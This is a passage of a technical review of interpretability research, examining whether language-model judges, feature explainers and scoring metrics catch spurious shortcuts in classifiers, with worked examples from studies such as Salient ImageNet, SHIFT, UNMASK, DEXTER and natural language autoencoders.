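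The workers saw the five photographs in a class that most activated the neuron, heatmaps of the regions that activated it, and copies of the photographs altered to exaggerate whatever the neuron detected. They decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as spurious for that class if most workers chose a separate object or the background, and as core otherwise. They labelled 630 class-neuron pairs spurious, about 13% of the total. The same neuron can get both labels, as with one that responds to flowers, which is core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies.

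Some votes were close. For one neuron and the Alpine ibex, a wild mountain goat, three workers voted for spurious and two for core. According to their written reasons, the two who voted for core thought the heatmaps highlighted the animal. The other three thought the heatmaps highlighted the background, which two of them identified as a mountain. None of the workers discussed whether a mountain is good evidence for a mountain goat.

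Wang and colleagues publish the five answers for every pair on a website, so anyone could count how often the workers agreed. The 95.3% reported in their paper is instead the share of pairs for which workers confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing across a wider set of photographs.

Even a modest error rate among the workers would matter, because spurious pairs are rare. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 pairs are spurious and each worker independently mislabels 20% of pairs. The majority label will then be wrong for about 5.8% of pairs. It will correctly identify 471 of the spurious pairs but also label 261 of the 4,500 core pairs as spurious. More than a third of the "spurious" labels would be wrong, and an automated judge would be right to accept those features.

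### Water behind a boat

The workers were asked about location, so under their rule anything outside the object is spurious. Wang and colleagues suggest that a program could apply this rule by checking whether most of the highlighted pixels fall outside the object. The program would be consistent, but it would mark the water behind a boat as spurious no matter where the classifier was used.

Whether the water is a defect depends on where that is. Take an extreme classifier that reports a boat whenever a picture contains water and never otherwise, and suppose that half the pictures in each place show a boat:

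| Where the classifier is used | Boat pictures with water | Other pictures with water | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photographs | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Camera above a harbour | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Survey of boats washed ashore by a storm | 20% | 60% | 30% |

Water is good evidence of a boat in holiday photographs, so a classifier should give it some weight alongside the boat itself. In pictures taken above the harbour, water is always present and therefore carries no information. After the storm it is misleading, because most of the boats lie on land and many of the other pictures show empty sea. A judge told only that the classifier relies on water has to guess which kind of picture the classifier will be used on. If it assumes ordinary photographs, it will approve a classifier that fails after a storm.

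Context also helps real classifiers in some cases and hurts them in others. Wang and colleagues ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly they showed the spurious cues. All 89 classifiers they tested were less accurate overall on the photographs with the weakest cues. But in some classes, the classifiers did worse when the cue was present, because it was more strongly associated with another class.

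A fair test of an automated judge must either specify where the subject model will be used or include only shortcuts that no plausible use would justify.

### Gender in biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and made the intended task explicit. They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They built a training set from it in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every training example right by recognising either profession or gender.

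SHIFT adds a person's judgement to settle the matter:

1. The researchers train a simple classifier on the internal activity of a language model as it reads the biographies.
2. They use sparse autoencoders to split this activity into features, and estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answer.
3. A person inspects the influential features and decides which are irrelevant to the profession.
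4. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero. They can then retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

With Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the researchers found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on biographies in which both professions included equal numbers of men and women:

| Classifier | Answers that match the profession | Answers that match the gender |
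|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After removing the features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% |

With retraining, the human judgements worked as well as balanced training data. But the researchers had built the bias themselves and knew that gender was the unwanted cue. A few of the 67 decisions could also have been wrong without noticeably changing the accuracy figures.

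A language model could take over the third step, but there would be a real risk of it approving spurious features. Because most nurses are women, for example, it could classify a feature that responds to "she" as useful knowledge about nursing.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, automated SHIFT in a way that avoids this question. In its test of spurious correlations, a probe chooses the features to remove. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the unwanted label, here gender, and the test removes the features that contribute most to its predictions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

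score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the human choices in the table would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, before retraining. A high *SAEBench* score means the autoencoder has separated gender from profession. Because the benchmark specifies in advance that gender is unwanted, its scores don't measure whether a language model would label gender as unwanted.

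### Patterns that should not matter

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) leaves the judgement to a language model. It gives GPT-4o a description of a text-classification task and batches of 40 unlabelled examples, and asks for patterns that might correlate with a label but are "not logically necessary for the classification". For each pattern, GPT-4o also writes a short program that checks whether a text contains it. At this stage GPT-4o has no information about the classifier, so its proposals depend only on the task description, the texts and its own judgement of what should matter.

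The pipeline then runs the programs on the training data, discards patterns that do not predict a label, and keeps the ten with the best combined scores. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's predicted probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than three percentage points, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier exploits.

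The pipeline rediscovered two known shortcuts in the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second. Classifiers tend to predict an implication when the sentences share many words, and a contradiction when the second contains a negation such as "never". A classifier built on the language model BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns, and one built on the related model RoBERTa exploited six.

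The judgements look less reliable for online comments, where the classifier must detect toxicity. GPT-4o had proposed all of these patterns as spurious:

| Pattern | Fall in BERT's predicted probability of toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
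| Religious keywords | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

Mentioning Muslims or gay people does not make a comment toxic, so most judges would call heavy reliance on such words a defect. But insults are one of the things that make a comment toxic, so GPT-4o seems to have raised a false alarm about insults, the pattern with the largest effect.

Its choice is partly defensible. The edited comments were supposed to stay toxic, and a human reviewer found that 49 of 50 sampled comments had kept their label. If BERT's estimate falls by 67 points when an insult takes another form, BERT depends too much on a few words. The defect would then be that BERT overlooks other insults, and making it ignore "idiot" would not fix that. The figures also overstate each pattern's individual effect, because the pipeline removed several patterns together when they appeared in the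 same comment.

GPT-4o's error is clearer for film reviews. All ten surviving patterns consisted of words of praise or criticism, such as "excellent" and "terrible", which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. The pipeline had enough examples to test eight of them, and BERT exploited none of those eight. Removing a pattern changed BERT's prediction by only 0.67 points on average.

Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because the causal test stopped the false alarms. It worked because replacing "excellent" with other praise leaves the review positive, and BERT evidently recognised the other praise. The test showed that BERT did not depend on those particular words. But when a classifier does depend on a pattern, as with the insults, the test cannot determine whether it should.

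The statistical filter may even make false alarms more prominent, because it favours the patterns that best predict the label, and these are often legitimate evidence. Acting on the false alarms can reduce accuracy. When the researchers erased the eight review patterns from BERT's internal activity, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Gentler corrections made little difference.

No one labelled GPT-4o's proposals as spurious or legitimate, so the accuracy of its judgements is unknown. The closest substitute for such labels is a list of eight identity groups that people had annotated in the comments. The final patterns covered six of them and missed "male" and "female". GPT-4o may have failed to detect gendered words or classed them as relevant, or a later filter may have dropped them after GPT-4o proposed them.

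The known errors are false alarms, which the prompt encourages. The prompt provides no way to answer that a pattern is legitimate, and it allows up to five spurious patterns per reply. For the sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 125 batches, an average of exactly five per batch.

Even a correct judgement about identity words does not settle what to do about them. Ravuru and Srivastava used one retraining method to compare their patterns with a simple list of words that predict toxicity. The model retrained with their patterns was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned any of the eight groups, but it missed more of the toxic comments that mentioned them. A forum might prefer that model if it wants to avoid silencing minorities, but might not if it mainly wants to protect them from abuse.

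### A judge that has been given the answer

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to review attributions. One of the models they study diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. In its training data, half of the X-rays of healthy knees had a hospital tag, the letter L or R, at the edge, compared with 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. The model learned to treat the tag as a sign of health. In the group where it did worst, it was right only 3% of the time.

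The system computes SHAP values for the pixels and divides the regions that raised the score into seven clusters. A critic, usually GPT-4o, receives the X-ray, a map of the clusters and a description of the diagnosis, and writes a comment on each cluster. A second call to a language model turns each comment into a yes or no. The system then retrains the subject model to ignore the rejected clusters.

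Koebler and colleagues report these "verdict accuracies" on the knees:

| Model that reviewed the clusters | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

The type of error is unclear because the paper defines the measure in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of rejected clusters that overlap a tag. In the appendix, it is the share of tag-overlapping clusters that the judge rejects. If 100 clusters overlap a tag and a judge rejects 50 clusters, 42 of which overlap one, it scores 0.84 by the first definition and 0.42 by the second. GPT-4o-mini's result could therefore mean that 58% of the clusters it rejected did not overlap a tag, or that it accepted 58% of the clusters that did.

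Neither reading would give a rate of approval, because the prompt identifies the spurious feature. It includes an explanation that the letters mark the left or right leg, and the statement that "Markers are spurious features and should not be considered relevant". The prompt for a second subject model, which classifies skin lesions, likewise identifies coloured bandages as spurious. The critic only has to recognise the marker or bandage and follow the instruction. GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can do this, but an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut could not write such a prompt.

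Some of the misses probably come from how the system prepares the evidence. With three clusters instead of seven, accuracy dropped from 0.86 to 0.68, presumably because a tag more often shared a cluster with part of the knee. The second model has instructions to accept such a mixed cluster if it covers a large part of the knee, so a tag can pass even if the critic described it as spurious.

For the skin lesions, the system is stricter and rejects every cluster that does not cover the lesion. This removes shadows and reflections that nobody had listed as shortcuts. It may also remove legitimate context, since a doctor might consider sun damage on the surrounding skin.

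The corrections helped even when the judge was weak. Accuracy in the worst group of knees rose by 16 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 9 with GPT-4o-mini. Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging also reviewed clusters from both datasets and agreed with the system's choices in 88% of cases. This is a useful check, but the judge that made those choices already had information about what to reject.

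### Asking for a verdict

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) ask for a judgement most directly, in *DEXTER*. Their system explains a class without using real photographs. It adjusts a written prompt until an image generator draws pictures that the subject model assigns to the class, and GPT-4o mini captions 50 of them. A second copy of GPT-4o mini reads the captions and writes a report, which "must end saying if the class is biased or not" and must give reasons either way. Unlike GPT-4o in *UNMASK*, this model can conclude that there is no bias.

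Carnemolla and colleagues applied the system to 30 classes from Salient ImageNet. Human annotators had labeled all five leading neurons as spurious in 15 of the classes, including snorkels and dogsleds, and as core in the other 15, including lions and cellos. Comparing the system's verdicts with these labels would be a good test, but the researchers do not report how many agreed. In their examples from four classifiers, the system rated the lion class as unbiased and the baseball player class as biased in all four.

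They did test whether the reports described the classifier correctly. They added visual details from each report to a plain request, such as "a picture of a snorkel mask", and counted how many of 100 generated pictures the classifier assigned to the requested class. The details raised the average count from 65 to 81. For snorkels, adding "young individuals and sharks" raised the count from 41 to 94. But some of the gains may have come from clearer requests. "A picture of a puck" scored 0 and a version that mentioned ice hockey scored 79, perhaps because the plain request had produced pictures of the wrong kind of puck.

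A report can easily describe a background in approving terms. The phrase "natural habitat" appears for howler monkeys, whose leading neurons are all spurious according to the human labels, and also for lions and tigers, whose leading neurons are all core. "The classifier relies on green leaves behind the monkey" would suggest a shortcut, but "natural habitat" makes the same leaves sound like legitimate context.

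Carnemolla and colleagues published four reports for which the right verdict is clearer. They trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced photographs and the other on photographs with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. GPT-4o mini described the skewed classifier's younger class as one that "may exhibit some bias" and its older class as biased. It described both of the balanced classifier's classes as unbiased, so all four verdicts were consistent with the training data.

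The reasons were less accurate than the verdict. For the younger class of the skewed classifier, the report first objected to skin tones and idealised faces, and only then mentioned a "slight focus" on men. The captioning instructions may have contributed, because they ask for each person's ethnicity and age but not their gender. If the photographs were skewed only by gender, most of the reasons given for the correct verdict were wrong. A developer who followed the report might have collected photographs of people with more varied skin tones without correcting the gender imbalance.

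The judge was also inconsistent about which features it accepted. For the balanced classifier's younger class, it accepted neutral expressions because they match "common perceptions of young adults". For the older class, it warned that serious or neutral faces might reinforce a stereotype. Neither report addressed whether expression is proper evidence of age. Accepting a feature because it is familiar, as the judge did for the younger class, could lead it to approve a shortcut that matches a stereotype.

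One hundred online workers rated how well each report identified the presence or absence of gender bias. The average ratings were 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5 for the two classes of the skewed classifier, and 3.9 for both classes of the balanced one. The workers knew which classifier had been skewed, so they could check each verdict. But a rating of 4 does not show whether a report named the right bias or reached the right verdict for other reasons.

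*LINE* also examines neurons from Salient ImageNet, but readers must decide for themselves whether the features are spurious. For the bathing cap class, where all five leading neurons are spurious, it gives each neuron only a short label and a generated picture. It therefore cannot excuse a shortcut, but it does not flag one either. Its labels can also be wrong. It labeled one neuron "graduation attire", although pictures of graduation attire activated the neuron only weakly. The paper attributes this to a starting vocabulary with nothing close to what the neuron detects. A judge that relied on this label to call the neuron harmless or defective would be assessing a feature that the classifier does not have.

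The *DEXTER* reports could provide a first estimate of how often a judge approves of shortcuts. The estimate would be the share of reports that conclude the class is unbiased, among those that correctly name a spurious feature. It would be rough, because only 15 reports cover the spurious classes. Even if all 15 named the right feature and none excused it, the true approval rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

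## Checks of the descriptions given to features inside models

Nobody knows in advance what a feature in a working model responds to, but researchers can check a description by studying more examples, writing text that should activate the feature, or switching the feature on and observing what changes. An explainer biased toward sensible descriptions should mislabel word-fragment features as topic features more often than the reverse.

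### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily people find meaning in a feature's top examples. They collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. In the top sentences from novels, characters took documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. An explainer given only one of these collections could have written a confident description that the other two would contradict.

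Two annotators then examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random selections. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions and so can't be expected to represent any single thing. Finding a pattern therefore hardly helped distinguish a meaningful neuron from an arbitrary mixture.

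The patterns arose partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often share a subject. The annotators' habits also mattered, since one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The 25 neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. These rates may not apply to SAE features, which are meant to have a single meaning.

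### Which way the errors lean

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, checked the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The descriptions came from Delphi, an open-source program that works from activating examples. To pass, a description had to cover most of the feature's activity, be short, survive edge cases, set clear boundaries and include any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed:

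| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Described inputs when the feature seemed to concern the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and times for a feature that needed 14 |

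One of the two false descriptions, "short substrings", is only a vaguer account of a spelling pattern. The other gave a word in place of a topic, naming the preposition "on" when the feature responds to nouns related to television. Neither put a topic in place of a fragment, but two cases are too few to show whether errors tend towards topics or fragments. Parkhamchuk and Payne also did not sort the broad and narrow descriptions by whether they leaned towards meaning. If the 50 features are typical, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

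The descriptions might be tidier than the features because the strongest activations often looked clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, looked much noisier.

The case study in *DECODE* covers all 16,384 features of an SAE for the larger Gemma-2-9B and separates errors by direction. Each feature had descriptions from three language models. Three experts each labelled features by hand for about two hours, and a classifier extended each expert's labels to the remaining features. The table gives the hand labels, with the final totals in brackets:

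| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions capture the shared pattern | 41 (8,403) | 40 (7,567) | 61 (7,319) |
| Missed syntax | They leave out a surface pattern, such as a word ending | 3 (70) | 6 (1,187) | 4 (820) |
| Missed context | They leave out a topic, domain or tone | 2 (731) | 3 (243) | 2 (590) |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 16 (7,123) | 20 (7,369) | 25 (7,613) |
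| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26 (57) | 16 (18) | 14 (42) |

In one example of incoherent splitting, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a second feature.

An explainer biased towards meaning should miss syntax more often than context. The final totals do not show whether this happened, because missed syntax makes up 9% of the combined syntax and context errors for expert 1, 83% for expert 2 and 58% for expert 3. The classifier learned from only a handful of labels. Its input was eleven numbers per feature, such as scores and activation statistics, with no text, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a description left out a suffix or a subject.

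The hand labels are more trustworthy. With help from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the researchers later spent about eight hours relabelling the 233 features that the experts had judged by hand. On a measure of agreement with the new labels, where 1 is perfect, the experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The new labels included 16 cases of missed syntax and 11 of missed context. This is a slight lean towards meaning, but if both kinds of miss were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 44% of the time.

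The balance also depends on how many features of each kind there were, which the study does not report. Suppose 40 of the 233 features responded to surface patterns and 100 to contexts. The explainers would then have missed 40% of the surface patterns and 11% of the contexts, a strong bias towards meaning. With 100 surface patterns and 40 contexts, they would have missed 16% of the surface patterns and 28% of the contexts, a bias towards surface patterns.

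Both errors are defined as omissions, so the counts do not measure how often an explainer substituted a sensible topic for the missing suffix. They may also understate missed syntax, because the checkers can miss it too. One expert said "surface-level patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones". Another expert read the descriptions before the examples, which seems to have influenced their first judgement, and later reversed three labels.

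Noisy activation was far more common than either error, at 43% to 46% of all features. Any coherent description of such a feature gives it more meaning than it has, yet 58% of the noisy features in the relabelled set counted as well explained by automatic scores alone. Such descriptions may do more than either error to make features seem sensible, though some of these features might have a pattern the experts could not find. A feature that helps produce the model's next word, like seven of the 50 that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked, could look noisy to someone who examines only the inputs.

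### Single words described as categories

Testing a feature on new text can reveal things that its top-activating examples do not. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that proposes several descriptions of a feature, writes sentences to test them and measures the feature's response. They compared its descriptions with those from Neuronpedia, a public website that publishes automated descriptions of features. Both methods used GPT-5 and started from the same top examples.

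In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction in the subject model's activity. For each feature, this explainer proposed several descriptions, another model wrote texts from each one, and the subject model processed the texts. Training then favoured the description whose texts activated the feature most over a plausible alternative whose texts activated it less.

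Both papers give examples in which Neuronpedia's description was too broad:

| Neuronpedia's description | What the tests pointed to | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based contexts such as habitats, animals or planets | The word "terrestrial" and the fragment "restrial" | Han and colleagues |
| Java exceptions in code, especially invalid-argument errors | The string "IllegalArgument" | Han and colleagues |
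| Negative contractions with "n't" | "can't", but not "won't" or "don't" | Han and colleagues |
| Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | "Hates" in film titles | He and colleagues |
| Code related to web development | The Dart programming language | He and colleagues |

The first two rows fit the suspected bias best, because they replace a string of letters with a subject. The next two replace a single word with a grammatical class, and the last replaces a narrow topic with a broad one. All five generalise from a particular item to a familiar category that contains it.

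In the film-title case, GPT-5 had described the feature for Neuronpedia as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". "Hates" is such a verb, so top examples containing it would support this description. As a test, a language model wrote a sentence from the description, about an analyst who checks, signs and sends a report. The feature's activation was 0, despite the three suitable verbs. A text written from *SAEExplainer*'s description, with invented titles such as "She Hates Paris", reached 12.44, more than four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records. He and colleagues call the grammatical description "plausible but spurious".

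The test refutes the grammatical description but does not fully establish the new one. The text contained both the word and the titles, so either might have mattered more. Testing a title such as "She Loves Paris" and an ordinary sentence about someone who hates Paris would help show which did. The new description also says the titles have "provocative or humorous themes", which the activation score does not show. Even an explainer that learned from activations can add a sensible-sounding interpretation to a correct observation.

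Failures of this kind are common. He and colleagues measured how often text written from a description activated the feature. Across six layers in three models, it did so 19% to 54% of the time for Neuronpedia's GPT-5 descriptions and 27% to 58% of the time for *SAEExplainer*'s. These figures do not show in which direction the failed descriptions erred, and the worked examples in both papers were chosen to illustrate the advantages of a new method. *SAGE*'s main tests covered only ten features in each of twelve layers. Its prompt also includes instructions to look for prefixes and suffixes and to prefer specific patterns, which may explain part of its advantage over Neuronpedia.

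A model that processes Java code needs to recognise the string "IllegalArgument", so a feature for it is not in itself a defect. It would be a defect in, for example, a program that ranks bug reports by urgency and gives extra weight to any report containing that string. If the feature were described as "Java exceptions", the program would appear to recognise serious errors in general, and a developer would have no reason to test it on other errors.

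### Birds in place of branches

In images, the surroundings of a feature can mislead an explainer in the same way. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, removed the surroundings altogether. They used vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns a picture into internal activity and a language model puts that activity into words. They gave the encoder a plain white image and added the direction of one SAE feature at every position in a chosen layer:

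new activity = activity for the white image + α × feature direction

The intervention added a feature, with strength α, while the model processed a blank image. The language model was then prompted to describe what it "sees". Because the image is blank, most of the answer's content should come from the added feature, though the language model's tendencies can still affect the wording. Random directions gave much worse descriptions.

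The usual method gives the explainer the five photographs that most activate the feature. For one feature, this method produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The photographs presumably contained birds because birds sit on branches. Steering also brought out more textures and repeating patterns, and a feature for the blur of an out-of-focus background. These are easy to miss in a photograph with an animal in the foreground.

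The researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active region of the image. They counted cases in which steering gave a description of the background and the photographs led to a description of an animal. Steering's own score of zero follows from that definition. The more informative comparison is between two ways of presenting the same photographs:

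| Subject model | Inactive regions hidden | Whole photograph with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 23 of 300 | 125 of 300 |
| InternVL3 | 19 of 300 | 125 of 300 |

The paper gives the Gemma 3 heatmap result as 47.7%, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, so either the percentage or the count must be wrong. Either way, hiding the animal prevented most of the errors. The explainers could describe branches when nothing else was visible, but they often named the animal when the heatmap only marked the branches as important. This could reflect an expectation that features detect objects, or just difficulty reading heatmaps. The 300 features were also selected as extreme cases, so the error must be rarer among features in general.

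An error in a feature's description can hide a shortcut if it adds the object the model is supposed to detect. For example, if a bird classifier relied on a feature that responds to branches, the description "bird on a branch" would make the classifier's reliance on the background look legitimate.

Steering alone does not fully solve the problem, because its descriptions did worse on most of the paper's measures. For Gemma 3, a picture generated from a steering description activated the feature more than a random photograph in 68% of cases, compared with 79% for descriptions from photographs with heatmaps. Combining photographs and steering raised this to 84%. But the combined method with heatmaps still described 116 of the 300 features as animals, so the best-scoring method kept nearly all of the error.

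### True themes and invented details

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describe a model's whole activity at one token instead of a single feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to turn the numbers that represent this activity into text and the other to rebuild the numbers from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes text that strays from ordinary language, but it does not directly reward true statements.

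Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts made false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about details, and most of the false details fit the theme. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the system named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. True claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than isolated details.

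Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four systems that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. Another used only the explanation to answer questions about the source, such as its topic or tense:

| Subject model | Claims that the source contradicts or does not support | Share of the explanation they fill | Questions answered correctly |
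|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

In one case, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but it offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other inventions. A claim that the source doesn't support may still describe the model correctly, because a model's activity can include words it is about to write. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a flat rate.

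The reward helps explain why invented details remain in explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a scoring model used explanations to pick out the true account of an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation can therefore identify an activation without being reliable about individual facts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports extensions that reduce false claims, but also finds that long training can harm performance on some auditing tasks.

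This pattern of errors is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because the descriptions usually get the theme right, but a shortcut is often a detail, like the copyright tag in the horse photographs. An auditor would have little reason to suspect an invented detail that fits the theme.

Still, these explanations have exposed at least one odd cause that a more sensible account could have hidden. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that drew a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the autoencoder's texts referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker because of very slight cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found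 prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

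## Do the scores used to grade explanations catch a wrong story?

Researchers usually rely on automatic scores to decide which feature descriptions to trust. For all the common scores, a language model, called the scorer, reads a description and some pieces of text and predicts where the feature is active. More accurate predictions give a higher score. But a false description can also lead to accurate predictions, and how often it does depends on which texts the test contains.

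### Three ways to grade a description

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring along with its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. The scorer estimates the neuron's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real values:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here, a is the real activity on a token, s is the estimate, ā and s̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the test. Suppose the real activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 8 and 0. Estimates of 0, 0, 10 and 0 score 1, because correlation ignores scale. Estimates of 0, 0, 10 and 10 score 0.58, because the second 10 falls on a token where the neuron is inactive. The usual test has ten excerpts, five on which the neuron is highly active and five chosen at random.

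Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the excerpt has marks around some tokens, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Balanced accuracy summarises the answers in either test:

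balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of non-activating examples rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5, and so does accepting everything. In tests on more than 500 features, the median description scored 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, while descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. The ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

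### A false description that scores 0.94

Suppose a model reads doctors' notes to detect pneumonia, and one of its features is active whenever a note contains the word "portable", as in "portable chest X-ray". An explainer describes the feature as "notes about chest infections". Of the excerpts that activate the feature, 90% concern chest infections, compared with 2% of random excerpts. In a detection test, a scorer that applies this description perfectly will accept 90% of the activating excerpts and reject 98% of the random ones. The balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.98) ÷ 2 = 0.94.

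If we replace half of the non-activating excerpts (the negatives) with notes about chest infections that don't contain "portable", the scorer wrongly accepts all of these notes, so it rejects only 49% of the negatives overall. Balanced accuracy falls to (0.90 + 0.49) ÷ 2, or about 0.70.

| Negatives in the test | Score for "notes about chest infections" | Score for "the word 'portable'" |
|---|---|---|
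| All random | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Half random, half chest infections without the word | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| All chest infections without the word | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The substitution scores far above the typical description when the negatives are random. It loses that advantage only when the test includes hard negatives, which contain what the description names but do not activate the feature. Like other tests of faithfulness, hard negatives would not catch a description that names the right feature but presents it as sensible. For example, "the word 'portable', a sensible sign of serious illness" would score 1.00 in every row.

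Hard negatives are scarce in the data that produced the shortcut. If the hospital used portable scanners for nearly all its pneumonia patients, few of its notes describe pneumonia without mentioning them. Someone would have to write such notes or get them from another hospital. In the image experiments, SAIA's predictiveness score did better than it would have with random negatives, because all its test pictures contained the object.

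Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of random negatives. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random excerpt is unlikely to contain the relevant word, and the test cannot show whether a feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Delphi program, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't". An overly broad description that mentions just "stop" can still score well.

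Simulation has the same gap. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and a description that reads "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score unless one of the test's five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that a test includes one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

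The choice of activating examples also matters. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature that was most active on text about buffers. An explainer given only the strongest examples described it as "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. When the explainer received examples from the whole range of activity, its description also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature responds partly to a string of letters. The researchers scored both descriptions on examples from the whole range. The second description was better and scored higher, with 0.95 in fuzzing and 0.93 in detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first. But the first still beat the typical fuzzing score of 0.76 and matched the typical detection score of 0.74.

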